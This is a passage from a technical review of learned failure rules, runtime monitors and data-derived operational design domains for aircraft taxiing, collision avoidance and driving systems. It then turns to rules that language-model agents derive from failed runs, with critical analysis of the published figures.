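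With this monitor active, the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet (about 300 m) down its length. Black skid marks covered a long stretch of the white centerline there, and the network's estimates were wrong. The table shows two made-up segments of such a run.

| Segment | Time | Sky | Starting position | On skid marks for 10 steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
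| Before the markers | 10 am | Clear | 2 m left | No | Safe |
| At the markers | 10 am | Clear | 2 m left | Yes | Unsafe |

Without the column for skid marks, the two rows differ only in their labels, so no tree can separate them. Any tree must either miss the danger at the markers or raise an alarm for the whole run.

The second monitor included skid marks as a feature. Torfah and colleagues also lengthened the segments from 1 step to 10, which let the tree distinguish a long stretch of marks from a small patch that the aircraft can cross safely. After 10 steps on skid marks, the monitor switched to manual control, which brought the aircraft back to the centerline. Once the aircraft had passed the marks, the monitor switched back to TaxiNet.

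The learning algorithm could not have proposed this feature, so people had to look at where the remaining failures happened and work out what was unusual about the place. To use the rule, a real aircraft would also have to detect skid marks, and the researchers do not explain how it would do so. A detector that used the same camera as the network might have trouble in the same conditions.

Fremont and colleagues initially included features for the position and appearance of an artificial tire mark, then removed them because the mark had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. That finding may have been correct for the mark they tested, but it did not show that a long stretch of marks covering the centerline would be harmless.

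### Missing error rates

Torfah and colleagues show example runs with and without the monitors, but they do not report a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for either monitor. Readers therefore cannot calculate the monitors' precision or recall, or tell how often a pilot would have to take over.

The first monitor may have missed many failures. Its alarms came mainly in the afternoon, but in the 2020 tests TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning. It is also possible that the two studies used different versions of the network, or that the looser limit turned some morning failures into passes.

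A rule limited to cloudless afternoons could have matched at most about 12% of the failures in the 2020 tests, which is another reason for doubt. Half of the Scenic program's runs are in the afternoon and one in nine has a cloudless sky, so one in 18, or 5.6%, is on a cloudless afternoon. About 45% of the test runs failed, so even if every cloudless-afternoon run failed, those runs would make up only 5.6 / 44.8 of the failures. The actual monitor probably covered more, such as afternoons with light clouds, but only a published recall would show how much more.

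The monitor would also give answers for conditions that nobody simulated. All the training runs took place between 6 am and 6 pm, but a tree that tests whether the time is later than noon would put 10 pm in the same branch as 1 pm. The simulated handovers are also optimistic, because a simple controller replaced the pilot, who would need time to notice the alarm and take over.

### Rules that expire after retraining

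Fremont and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet on new images from a wide range of conditions. They compared several versions on about 4,000 runs each, using the 1.5 m limit.

| Version of the network | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
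| Retrained with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on randomly chosen conditions made performance consistent throughout the day for every type of cloud, and shadows no longer caused failures. If engineers kept the first monitor after this update, it would still take control from TaxiNet on clear afternoons, so the same rule would be less precise than before.

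An old monitor can also miss failures that retraining introduces, because it was learned from the original network's failures. The version with extra images did better at the intersection than the other retrained versions, but worse on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers continued training the version with an 82% pass rate and added more images of the intersection, and its pass rate fell to 73%.

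*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that even fine-tuning one component can invalidate all earlier analysis if testers treat the system as a single unit. The paper's tool divides a system into components with separate requirements, so testers only have to recheck the components that have changed. For TaxiNet, the finding that the controller works when it receives the true position would still hold after the network was retrained, but the monitor would no longer be valid because its training labels depend on the network's errors.

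A rule about the network's outputs can last longer. In a paper in the conference volume *Runtime Verification* (Katsaros and Nenzi, 2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues analyze an aircraft taxiing system without its network. From models of the controller and the aircraft, they work out which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, whatever network produces them. A monitor can check the actual estimates against this condition. It needs no feature for shadows or skid marks, and retraining the network does not make it obsolete, although changing the controller might. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the models. An airport also could not use it to decide in advance which weather or runways to avoid, as it could with the rules about clear afternoons and skid marks.

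### Refining a monitor with counterexamples

Torfah and colleagues discovered the problem with skid marks because they ran new simulations with the first monitor active. Torfah's group later made such checks part of the learning method. In a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, tested a variant of this method, which works in a loop:

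1. Simulate runs, label their segments and grow a decision tree.
2. Run new simulations in which the tree acts as the monitor.
3. Collect the counterexamples, which are missed dangers and false alarms.
4. Add them to the training data, grow a new tree from scratch and return to step 2.

In the simulations, a car drives near a parked car and brakes when the monitor raises an alarm. The main features are the steering angle, the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, and how fast those distances change. Each segment has 5 steps, and the horizon is 10 steps, or one second. Cluitmans ran the loop 50 times for each of three scenarios, with 2,000 new runs per round. The car follows a simple lane-keeping algorithm, so the experiment tests the method of learning a monitor but not its use on a neural network.

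In the first scenario, the cars collide if and only if they are in the same lane, and an extra feature records whether they are. The second scenario puts the cars in random lanes and removes this feature. In the third, the car pulls out of a parking space behind the parked car, which involves more steering.

| Scenario | Runs with a crash, no monitor | Runs with a crash, final monitor | Runs with an alarm, final monitor |
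|---|---|---|---|
| Shared lane recorded | 27.4% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Random lanes | 38.4% | 2.5% | 40.2% |
| Pulling out | 35.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% |

The first tree had only one question. The second monitor also worked well, since it raised alarms in only slightly more runs than would have ended in a crash. In the third scenario, 74.1% of runs had an alarm but only 35.5% would have crashed, so at least 38.6% of all runs, or about 60% of the harmless ones, had an unnecessary alarm. Precision was at most 48%, even though crashes were far more common than in real traffic. Cluitmans measured these rates on the set of runs that had supplied the first training data, so the rates on new runs may be somewhat worse.

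More rounds did not always help. In the third scenario, the alarm rate started relatively low but came close to 100% in some later rounds, which Cluitmans attributes to overfitting. The tree grew from 213 to 415 nodes, too many to read as a short failure rule. One reason for its size is that the danger depends on distance and speed together, which is hard for an ordinary tree to represent, as with the width × height fault.

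Running the monitor also hides some of the evidence needed to improve it. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the alarm may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented the crash. A label based on what happened next would be "safe" in both cases, so the next tree trained on those labels could miss a real danger. Torfah and colleagues suggest evaluating the system both with and without the monitor. Cluitmans could not compare individual runs this way, because braking changed the sequence of random numbers that the simulator used afterwards.

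Counterexamples cannot make up for a missing feature either. At the skid marks, the loop would keep adding segments with the same feature values and opposite labels. But if the same kind of counterexample keeps appearing, engineers have good reason to examine those runs for something the features do not record.

### Switching to another controller

A false alarm does less harm if the monitor can switch to another learned controller before resorting to a slow fail-safe. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops such a monitor for cars with several controllers, which may each work best in different conditions. The monitor uses features such as weather and time of day to estimate each controller's probability of violating the safety requirement. It picks the controller with the lowest probability and uses the fail-safe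 only if even that probability is too high.

The estimate comes from logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. With the hour of the day as a single feature, the estimated risk can only rise or only fall as the day goes on. The original TaxiNet failed in the early morning, worked well in the late morning and became unreliable on clear afternoons. To describe this pattern, engineers would have to add another feature, such as the number of hours before or after 11 am.

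## Setting an operational design domain from data

An operational design domain (ODD) must specify in advance where a system may operate, whereas a runtime monitor can take control away from the system during a run. Engineers usually write the ODD by hand, early in development. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead compute one from recorded operating conditions.

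Engineers who define an operational design domain (ODD) claim that the system is acceptably safe everywhere inside it, even in untested conditions. They need evidence for that claim whether they wrote the ODD themselves or computed it, so excluding the conditions in a failure rule is not enough.

### What standards and aviation guidance ask for

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is a standard for automated driving that requires a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions, in which a class such as weather might branch into rain, fog and snow. It also sets requirements for the format of an operational design domain. According to prostep's *Fact Sheet* on the standard, one goal is to give operators and regulators a minimum set of attributes to refer to when they procure a vehicle.

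The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) also provides a taxonomy. Christensen and colleagues cite it when they divide an ODD into the parameters with their permitted ranges and the ways the parameters constrain one another. For instance, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility.

The stated scope of ISO 34503 excludes test procedures for ODD attributes and requirements for monitoring them. An ODD can therefore have the right format without any evidence that the system works inside it.

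Aviation guidance calls for more of that evidence. In 2026, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, released a proposed third issue of its AI guidance. Christensen and colleagues quote objectives from the second issue and list their counterparts in the third. The table compares these objectives with what a learned failure rule provides, using the emergency braking rule about fast pedestrians on curves as an example.

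| Demand | What a failure rule offers |
|---|---|
| A structured list of conditions and their ranges (ISO 34503, PAS 1883, EASA) | Only the few conditions that separated failures from passes. The braking rule gives no range for rain, fog or the car's own speed. |
| Data that meet stated quality requirements, such as being representative (EASA) | Often the opposite, because search-based testing concentrates on failures. |
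| Confirmation that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate (EASA) | Some help. A rule can expose part of a proposed ODD where the system does badly. |
| Verification that the trained model is stable across the whole ODD (EASA) | No evidence about conditions outside the rule. |
| Metrics, target values and thresholds for checking assumptions in service (EASA) | A condition to watch, but no target failure rate. |
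| Timely information for users about unsafe conditions (EASA) | A good match, if users can observe the conditions early enough. |

### Why boxes and convex shapes include too much

The simplest ODD gives each parameter its own range. This makes a rectangle with two parameters and a box with more, the same shape as the region covered by a leaf of a decision tree. A convex polytope can also have slanted sides, so it can express a limit on speed that falls as the wind rises, but it can't have dents, holes or separate parts.

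Christensen and colleagues tested such shapes on artificial domains whose true extent they knew. One domain consists of two discs with a radius of 1.5, centered at (−2.5, −2.5) and (2.5, 2.5). The smallest box around both has 4.5 times their combined area. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them, has twice their combined area because it fills the gap between the discs. If one disc stood for flying slowly at low altitude and the other for flying fast at high altitude, the hull would also permit medium speeds at medium altitudes, for which there are no records.

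They measured the overlap between each computed region and the true one as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. The hull scored 0.49 and their own method 0.86. On a ring-shaped domain the scores were about the same, 0.90 and 0.89, because the hole is only a sixteenth of the full disc. But the hull includes the whole hole, so if the hole represents the dangerous conditions, the hull counts all of them as part of the domain despite its high overlap.

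### Building a region from recorded conditions

Their method builds the region from individual records, in five steps:

1. Separate the records that belong inside the ODD from any that are known to belong outside. Set some of the inside records aside for step 5, and merge near-duplicates among the rest. The remaining inside records are the anchors.
2. Give each anchor a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, that measures how close a new condition is to it. For a single parameter, this "affinity" is exp(−d² / 2w²), where d is the distance to the anchor and w is the kernel's width. It is 1 at the anchor and falls toward 0 farther away.
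3. Combine the affinities a₁, a₂ and so on into a total of 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… Two anchors with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 give a total of 0.7.
4. Check the records known to belong outside. If any has a total affinity above a set limit, such as 0.01, take the worst one, narrow the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeat.
5. Choose the affinity that a condition needs to count as inside, using the records set aside in step 1. To exclude at most 10% of valid conditions with 999 such records, use the 100th-lowest affinity among them.

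The widths in step 2 depend on how close the anchors are to each other. With 1,000 anchors, the widest kernels are 2.6 times as wide as the typical gap between neighbors, enough to bridge it. With a single parameter, an anchor five typical gaps from its nearest neighbor gets a kernel only about 0.2 gaps wide, so the region stays small where data are sparse.

The guarantee in step 5 limits only how often the region leaves out valid conditions. It does not cover the more dangerous error of including conditions in which the system fails. Christensen and colleagues state that their region shows where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe. For example, because duplicates are merged, a condition that an aircraft met once counts as much as one it met a thousand times.

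Testers could use failed runs as outside records in step 4, so that the failures directly shape the boundary. But the adjustment guarantees exclusion only at those recorded points, so the domain could still include a dangerous region that testing never reached.

### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

The main application is a simplified research version of ACAS X, split into a vertical and a horizontal system. Christensen and colleagues used recorded states to compute a region for each system and compared it with the known ODD on a million test points. The last two rows of the table use the threshold from step 5, with a budget of 10%.

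| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Points in the computed region that are also in the known ODD | over 99% | over 99% |
| Points in the known ODD that the computed region includes | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The computed regions rarely extend beyond the known ODD, but they leave out about half of it because the recorded states never reached those parts. These percentages measure agreement between the two regions and don't measure how often the collision avoidance system fails in either.

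The comparison also does not test the method's main advantage, because both known ODDs are boxes. An engineer can write down the vertical one in four lines: ranges for the altitude difference, the aircraft's own vertical rate, and the time until closest approach, plus a list of possible previous advisories.

To test a harder shape, the researchers removed from the vertical ODD the states in which the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of new points from the removed part. The kernel method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when records from that part served as outside records. But a rule with two conditions, one on altitude difference and one on time, would exclude every such point. Where engineers can state an exclusion this simply, they should write it as a rule and use the kernel method only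 for the parts of the boundary they can't put into words.

The threshold becomes critical when there are more parameters. On an artificial domain with five parameters and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly included 86% of the test points outside the domain. In a separate test with thresholds from step 5, the method excluded at least 93.6% of outside points on each of three domains, including this one.

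Christensen and colleagues describe the result as interpretable, and an engineer can look up which records support a given condition. But an operator cannot read and remember a region with 622,110 anchors the way they can a failure rule.

### How many failure-free runs a safety claim needs

To claim that a system rarely fails inside a region, testers have to run it there and count the failures. Suppose it fails in a share p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n do pass, testers can rule out any p that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest p they cannot rule out is the 95% upper bound:

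(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 1 / 0.05, which is 2.996. A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 runs therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 meets the claim but has only a 37% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. Testers cannot discard a failed run and start again. To allow for one failure, they have to plan from the start to do about 4,750 runs.

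An ODD may consist of many regions, such as combinations of road type and weather. With 20 bounds at 95% confidence, one could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, testers can allow each a risk of 0.25% instead of 5%, similar to the correction for testing many groups in subgroup searches. The bound becomes about 6 / n, so each region needs about 6,000 clean runs, or 120,000 in total. At 1.2 minutes per simulation, as in the emergency braking study, this would take 100 days on one simulator.

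The runs used to compute the bound must be separate from those used to draw the regions. Suppose 3,000 runs contain 30 failures scattered at random. With enough features, an algorithm can draw small exclusions around all 30, which leaves 2,970 runs without failures. The formula would then give a bound of 0.1%, although new runs in the permitted region would still fail about 1% of the time.

The test runs must also resemble real operation, because the bound applies to the average over the tested mix of conditions. Suppose a system never fails in daylight but fails in 1% of runs at dusk, and only 30 of 3,000 test runs take place at dusk. There is about a 74% chance that all 3,000 runs will pass. If half of all runs in service are at dusk, the system will fail once in 200 runs, which is five times the bound. Testing dusk separately would fix this, but it would require thousands of runs at dusk.

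### Error bounds for the leaves of a decision tree

Uncertainty wrappers, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, combine bounds of this kind with a readable tree. A wrapper treats the learned model as a black box and estimates how likely its output is to be wrong in the current conditions. To keep the estimate cautious, *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) defines certainty as a lower bound on the probability of a correct output, at a stated level of confidence.

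*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how the wrapper works. A decision tree first divides the training cases by readable factors such as rain or distance. Separate calibration data, representative of the intended use, then provide an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf. Another component checks whether the system is within its intended scope, for example by comparing its GPS position with the permitted area.

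They tried this on YOLOv3, a neural network that had to detect pedestrians up to 25 m away in the CARLA simulator. The 1.2 million training cases covered all kinds of weather evenly. The calibration and evaluation sets, with about 400,000 cases each, followed ten years of real weather observations, and no simulated sequence contributed images to both. The bounds had a confidence level of 99.99%, at which a leaf with 3,000 clean cases would get a bound of 0.31% instead of 0.1%, by the calculation above.

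The tree's bounds were reliable, with an overconfidence score of almost zero, and they also showed that the detector was weak. The published variance implies that it was wrong in at least 28% of cases, so no valid bound for the whole system could be close to one in 1,000. The detector's results on consecutive images of the same pedestrian also tend to match, so 400,000 images provide much less evidence than 400,000 independent runs would. A calculation that treats every image as independent gives bounds that are too low.

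The study mainly examined whether other models could avoid the sudden jumps of a tree, which may assign very different error rates to pedestrians at 14.9 m and 15.1 m. A random forest was slightly more accurate overall, with a mean squared error of 0.119 against the tree's 0.122, but it appeared much more overconfident, with a score of 0.059 on that measure. Some of the difference in overconfidence may come from how it is measured. If the measure groups cases with exactly the same estimate, many of a forest's groups will contain only one case, with an observed error rate of either 0% or 100%.

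To define an ODD, engineers could include only the leaves whose bounds are low enough. The tree would then support a claim about safety as well as describe failures, as long as the confidence level accounts for the number of leaves.

### Boundaries from engineers and boundaries from data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach that aviation engineers normally take. They start with the conditions in which the whole aircraft has to work, then assign part of these to each subsystem and finally to the learned model. It makes sense to do this first because nobody can collect representative data without knowing what the data should represent. Engineers can also rule out an obviously dangerous condition without waiting for records of it.

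In an example from the same paper, the specification for a component used during takeoff covers speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this, so the real range would extend to, say, Mach 0.5. Operating data can reveal the mismatch, but whether to exclude cargo aircraft or extend the specification depends on what the component is for.

Neither approach protects against a missing parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if the ODD included another parameter. The skid marks that caused errors in TaxiNet would be an example.

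The case for using data is strongest where parameters interact in ways that engineers can't specify in advance, or where an older system has years of records but no complete description. Writing boundaries by hand is also a less settled process than textbooks suggest. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, mostly at suppliers and carmakers. All of them mentioned the lack of a standard format for ODDs. One described deriving the ODD from the intended uses, and another described starting with a rough ODD and adjusting both it and the uses until they fitted.

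Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the two approaches for a valet parking system. Engineers analyze hazards to choose the parameters and their first limits, and a decision tree then refines the limits using simulated runs. The published rules show why people should check the result:

- One rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD in certain light and visibility. Another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it in the same conditions, provided the rain is not too heavy. At 60 km/h on a dry day, both apply.
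- In heavier rain at those higher speeds, the car is inside the ODD when the "fog" value is at most 2,615 and outside when it is higher. The study measures fog by visibility in meters, so the rules appear to permit driving in thicker fog and forbid it in clearer air.

The contradiction may come from an omission, such as a missing upper limit on speed in the first rule. The fog rule looks more like a coincidence in the simulated runs. An engineer can spot both problems within minutes because the rules are readable, whereas a similar mistake in a region defined by kernels would be much harder to notice.

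### Checking the boundary in operation

A system also has to recognize when it leaves its ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the ODD. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation or other simple properties are unusual compared with the training images. The third looks for unusual activity inside the network.

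The table shows results on 2,212 synthetic images. The second and third columns are calculated from the published figures. An error means the network missed the runway or drew a wrong box.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Rejected images that had errors | Errors that got through, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 22% | 15.6% |
| Unusual images | 19.1% | 21% | 16.1% |
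| Unusual network activity | 10.6% | 38% | 16.2% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 10.5% |

Together, the monitors cut the errors that got through by about half, largely by rejecting many images. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have left errors in 12.0% of all images, not much more than the 10.5% left by the monitors. The ODD monitor's precision was 22%, barely above the base rate of 20.2%, so the network did almost as well outside its declared limits as inside them. A failure rule with this precision would be nearly useless, but an ODD can still be useful because it marks where engineers have evidence as well as where the system fails.

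The study also shows how much a written ODD, the data and the monitor can differ. Only 64% of the original training images were within the ODD's limits on position and attitude, so a region computed from all of them would have been wider than the engineers intended. The written ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the images came without weather records, so the monitor could not check this. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the images, the recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the fog. The monitor for unusual images caught almost all the errors in the thickest fog, but it rejected about 95% of the images to do so.

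## Language-model agents: rules written from failed runs

At each step, an agent built on a language model writes text, which may include a call to a tool such as a search engine or a database. The tool's output becomes part of the model's next input. The task arrives as a sentence, so testers have no list of settings such as speed or fog to put into a table. Researchers often leave it to a language model to decide which properties of a request matter. The model reads the record of a failed run and writes a rule in plain English.

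In an example from *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an agent was asked about the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It tried to look up "Viacheslav I of Kiev's maternal grandfather" in a single call, and the tool found no data. The rule written from this failure applies to any question about a specific family relationship. Under this rule, the agent first finds the people in between, so here it would look up the mother and then her father.

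### From one failure to a rule

RIMRULE builds its collection of rules in five steps:

1. Run the agent without any rules on a set of training tasks and keep the failed runs.
2. Give a language model each failed run together with a correct run of the same task. The model looks for the reasoning error that started the failure, ignores later errors that merely follow from it, and writes an if-then rule that mentions no details of the particular task.
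3. Add the rule to the agent's instructions and repeat the task. Discard the rule if the result does not improve.
4. Translate each rule into a fixed form with five fields, such as the topic, the recommended action and the category of tool. A language model also writes the list of permitted values for each field.
5. Consolidate the rules by deleting some and generalizing others.

When the agent receives a new task, a search over the five fields picks the most relevant rules and adds them to its instructions.

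Step 3 is an easy test because the agent repeats the task the rule was written for. The method also needs a correct run for every failure. Benchmarks can provide one, but testers rarely have one for failures in real use.

### Minimum description length

To consolidate the rules, Gao and colleagues use the principle of minimum description length. It prefers the explanation for which the explanation and the data it leaves unexplained take the least space to write down together. A longer explanation is worthwhile only if it shortens the rest by more than its own length. RIMRULE's version is

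cost = α × length of all rules − [k × log₂(k / n) + (n − k) × log₂(1 − k / n)]

Here n is the number of recorded failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets how much length matters. The part after the minus sign is roughly the number of bits needed to record which failures the rules correct.

Suppose there are 20 failures and three rules, A, B and C, each of length 8. With α = 0.5, each rule has a penalty of 4. Rule C only repeats what B already does.

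| Rules kept | Failures corrected | Cost of rules | Data cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 18 of 20 | 12 | 9.4 | 21.4 |
| A and B | 18 of 20 | 8 | 9.4 | 17.4 |
| A | 12 of 20 | 4 | 19.4 | 23.4 |

Deleting C lowers the total, so the algorithm deletes it. Deleting B as well would subtract 4 from the rules' part of the total but add 10 to the data's part, so B stays. The algorithm also tries to widen rules about one tool into rules about a whole category of tools, and it stops when no single change lowers the total.

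A weakness of the formula is that the data cost depends on how predictable the corrections are, not directly on how many there are. Correcting 2 of 20 failures gives the same data cost as correcting 18, and an empty collection, which corrects none, has a total cost of zero. Gao and colleagues argue that this does not matter in practice because the search starts from rules that work well and moves in small steps. That argument requires the starting rules to correct more than about half of the failures. If they corrected only 8 of 20, deleting a rule responsible for four of those corrections would lower the data cost from 19.4 to 14.4. Gao and colleagues also choose the value of α that gives the best accuracy on the recorded failures, as a further safeguard.

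### Gains on two benchmarks

Gao and colleagues tested RIMRULE on ToolHop, whose questions need several tool calls in a row, and on single-step requests from BFCL, which are hard because the agent must choose the right tool from a large set. The agent ran on Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the share of tasks it solved.

| | ToolHop | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL | BFCL, new tools |
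|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 26.5% | 35.1% | 50.1% | 45.0% |
| All candidate rules (72 for ToolHop, 151 for BFCL) | 27.6% | 42.1% | 54.8% | 47.6% |
| Consolidated rules (67 and 121) | 31.1% | 43.1% | 56.6% | 48.5% |

The gains are consistent but were measured on few tasks. The two ToolHop tests contain 70 and 51 tasks, so the improvements are about three more solved tasks on the first and four on the second. On a third set of multi-step requests, four rules raised the share solved with new tools from 46% to 60%, or seven more tasks out of 50.

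Showing the agent similar solved examples achieved about 70% of RIMRULE's gain on familiar tools. Fine-tuning the model on correct runs worked better than the rules in three of the four tests in the table, all except ToolHop with new tools. Adding the rules to the fine-tuned model improved it further in all four.

Consolidation removed only five of the ToolHop rules and 30 of the BFCL rules, so a person would still have a long list to read. It did better than asking a language model to merge the rules, which scored 27.5% on ToolHop and 52.1% on BFCL, no better than leaving the rules unmerged.

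Rules learned from one model's failures also improved a different model's performance in 11 of 12 tests. The exception was GPT-4o, which fell from 58.1% to 57.4% on ToolHop when given Llama 3.2's rules. A rule about one network's errors can stop applying when engineers retrain it, as with TaxiNet, but a rule such as looking up the mother first is sensible for any model.

Some of the published rules are less convincing. One is to resolve a relationship such as "paternal grandfather" directly with a genealogy tool, without looking up other immediate relatives. Another is to find a maternal grandfather by looking up each link in turn. An agent given both rules would have to work out which one suits its tools.

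### When stored rules carry errors forward

RIMRULE collects failures once, from an agent that has no rules yet. An agent that keeps learning while it works will write new rules from runs in which it followed the old ones. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, using three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. The table shows average success after the last round.

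| What the agent keeps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Records of its runs | 53.5% |
| Rules, summaries and skills inferred from the runs | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Storing the inferred guidance therefore did worse on average than storing the plain records. In a more direct comparison, all agents used guidance in the same way, but some kept it afterwards and others discarded it. On household chores, Llama 4 Scout solved 26.7% of tasks when it kept the guidance and 54.7% when it discarded it. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, which solved 92.7% when it kept the guidance and 96.0% when it discarded it.

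The researchers propose a mechanism they call error reproduction. Suppose a stored rule wrongly tells the agent to search the cabinets for the microwave. The agent does so, and the record of the run now contains the search. Even if someone deletes the rule, a language model that later reads this record may write the same rule again.

To look for this, Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that used it than on tasks that did not. They then traced which rules came from runs that had used a flagged rule. In most of six settings, these later rules were themselves flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 percentage points. This association does not show that errors were inherited, because the agent may retrieve particular rules for hard tasks, which also fail more often, and that would produce the same pattern.

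In a small experiment on the immediate effect of wrong rules, an agent solved 23% of 30 tasks without added rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. It solved about one fewer task with incorrect rules than with none, so most of the damage in the longer experiments may have come from repeated use or from other effects of storage.

One way the agent could use its records was through avoidance rules. A language model reads up to five failed runs of similar tasks, plus a successful one for contrast, and writes advice such as not to heat an object before picking it up. On the two benchmarks where the researchers compared fixed choices, always using avoidance rules was never the best. Plans drawn from successful runs did best on household chores, and action patterns from successful runs did best on shopping. An agent that chose among the options based on past results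 beat every fixed choice. It picked avoidance rules for 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of these picks were forced trials, so the percentages do not measure how much the rules helped.

These results do not contradict RIMRULE's, because RIMRULE stored only rules that passed a test and drew them from runs that no earlier rule had influenced. Checking does seem to matter, since the shopping agent's success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when another language model screened new rules before the agent stored them. But even checked rules can do harm in some designs. Adding the screened rules to the version that discards its guidance lowered success from 56% to 44%.

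### Advice, error types and task conditions

RIMRULE's rules begin with "if", so they are easy to mistake for failure rules. The table shows three statements that researchers could derive from the failed question about Viacheslav's grandfather.

| Product | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the agent | For a question about a distant relative, look up each link in turn. | Compare success with and without the advice. |
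| Error type | The agent broke the task down wrongly. | Check whether independent readers assign the same label. |
| Task condition | The agent fails more often on questions that involve two or more family links. | Measure precision and recall on new tasks. |

Only a task condition is a failure rule in the sense used for cars and aircraft. RIMRULE's experiments test the advice but do not measure how often the agent fails when the "if" part applies. The agent might answer most questions about relatives correctly without help. The condition would then predict failure poorly, even though the advice fixed one failure.

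Some of RIMRULE's rules also mix these products. In their translated form, several rules about choosing tools list "tool selection error" among their conditions, but nobody can check that condition until the agent has chosen a tool.

Turning the "if" parts into tested failure rules would require few additions to RIMRULE, because it already translates every new request into the fields its rules use. Testers could run the agent without advice on several hundred new tasks and compare its failure rate on tasks that match an "if" part with its rate on the rest.

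### What error types predict

Lists of error types usually come from reading many runs. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by hand, 30 for each combination of three models and ten office-style tasks. Roig found four recurring failures: acting without checking the facts, replacing a missing item with a plausible one, getting distracted by irrelevant data, and breaking down during complicated tool use.

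An error type predicts failure only if it is more common in failed runs than in successful ones. One of the models, IBM's Granite 4 Small, often guessed the names of database tables without looking them up. But it typically did this in its successful runs too, and recovered after reading the error messages, so guessing was a weak sign of failure. Still, advice based on this error helped. On one database task, an explicit instruction to look up the table structure first raised the model's successes from 13 out of 30 runs to 30 out of 30.

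The type of task predicted Granite's failures much better. Roig's counts add up to 154 failures in 300 runs, a base rate of 51%. Three of the ten tasks required calculations on CSV files, and 87 of those 90 runs failed. The rule "the task requires calculations on a CSV file" has a precision of 97% and a recall of 56% on these runs.

The precision is weak evidence about new kinds of CSV task, because all 90 runs came from three templates with varied details. The cause is also unclear. The other seven tasks had dedicated tools, such as one for querying databases, but for CSV files the agent had to realize it should write a program. It usually read the file and estimated the answer instead. The rule "no dedicated tool is available" matches exactly the same 90 runs, so these data cannot show which rule will hold elsewhere. Testers could find out by giving the agent a CSV tool.

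A collection of only failed runs cannot show how well an error type predicts failure, but it can show whether a label identifies a cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and traced each failure to its origin. It labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification." Of these failures, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a garbled handover between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a faulty task description. A developer who knows only the label cannot tell whether the verifier should have checked the source of a fact or the wording of the task.

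The same annotations suggest that unused evidence is a more useful target. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and the agents acted on it in only 7. The annotator judged that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. The agents were not rerun to test this, and no people checked the annotations for agreement.

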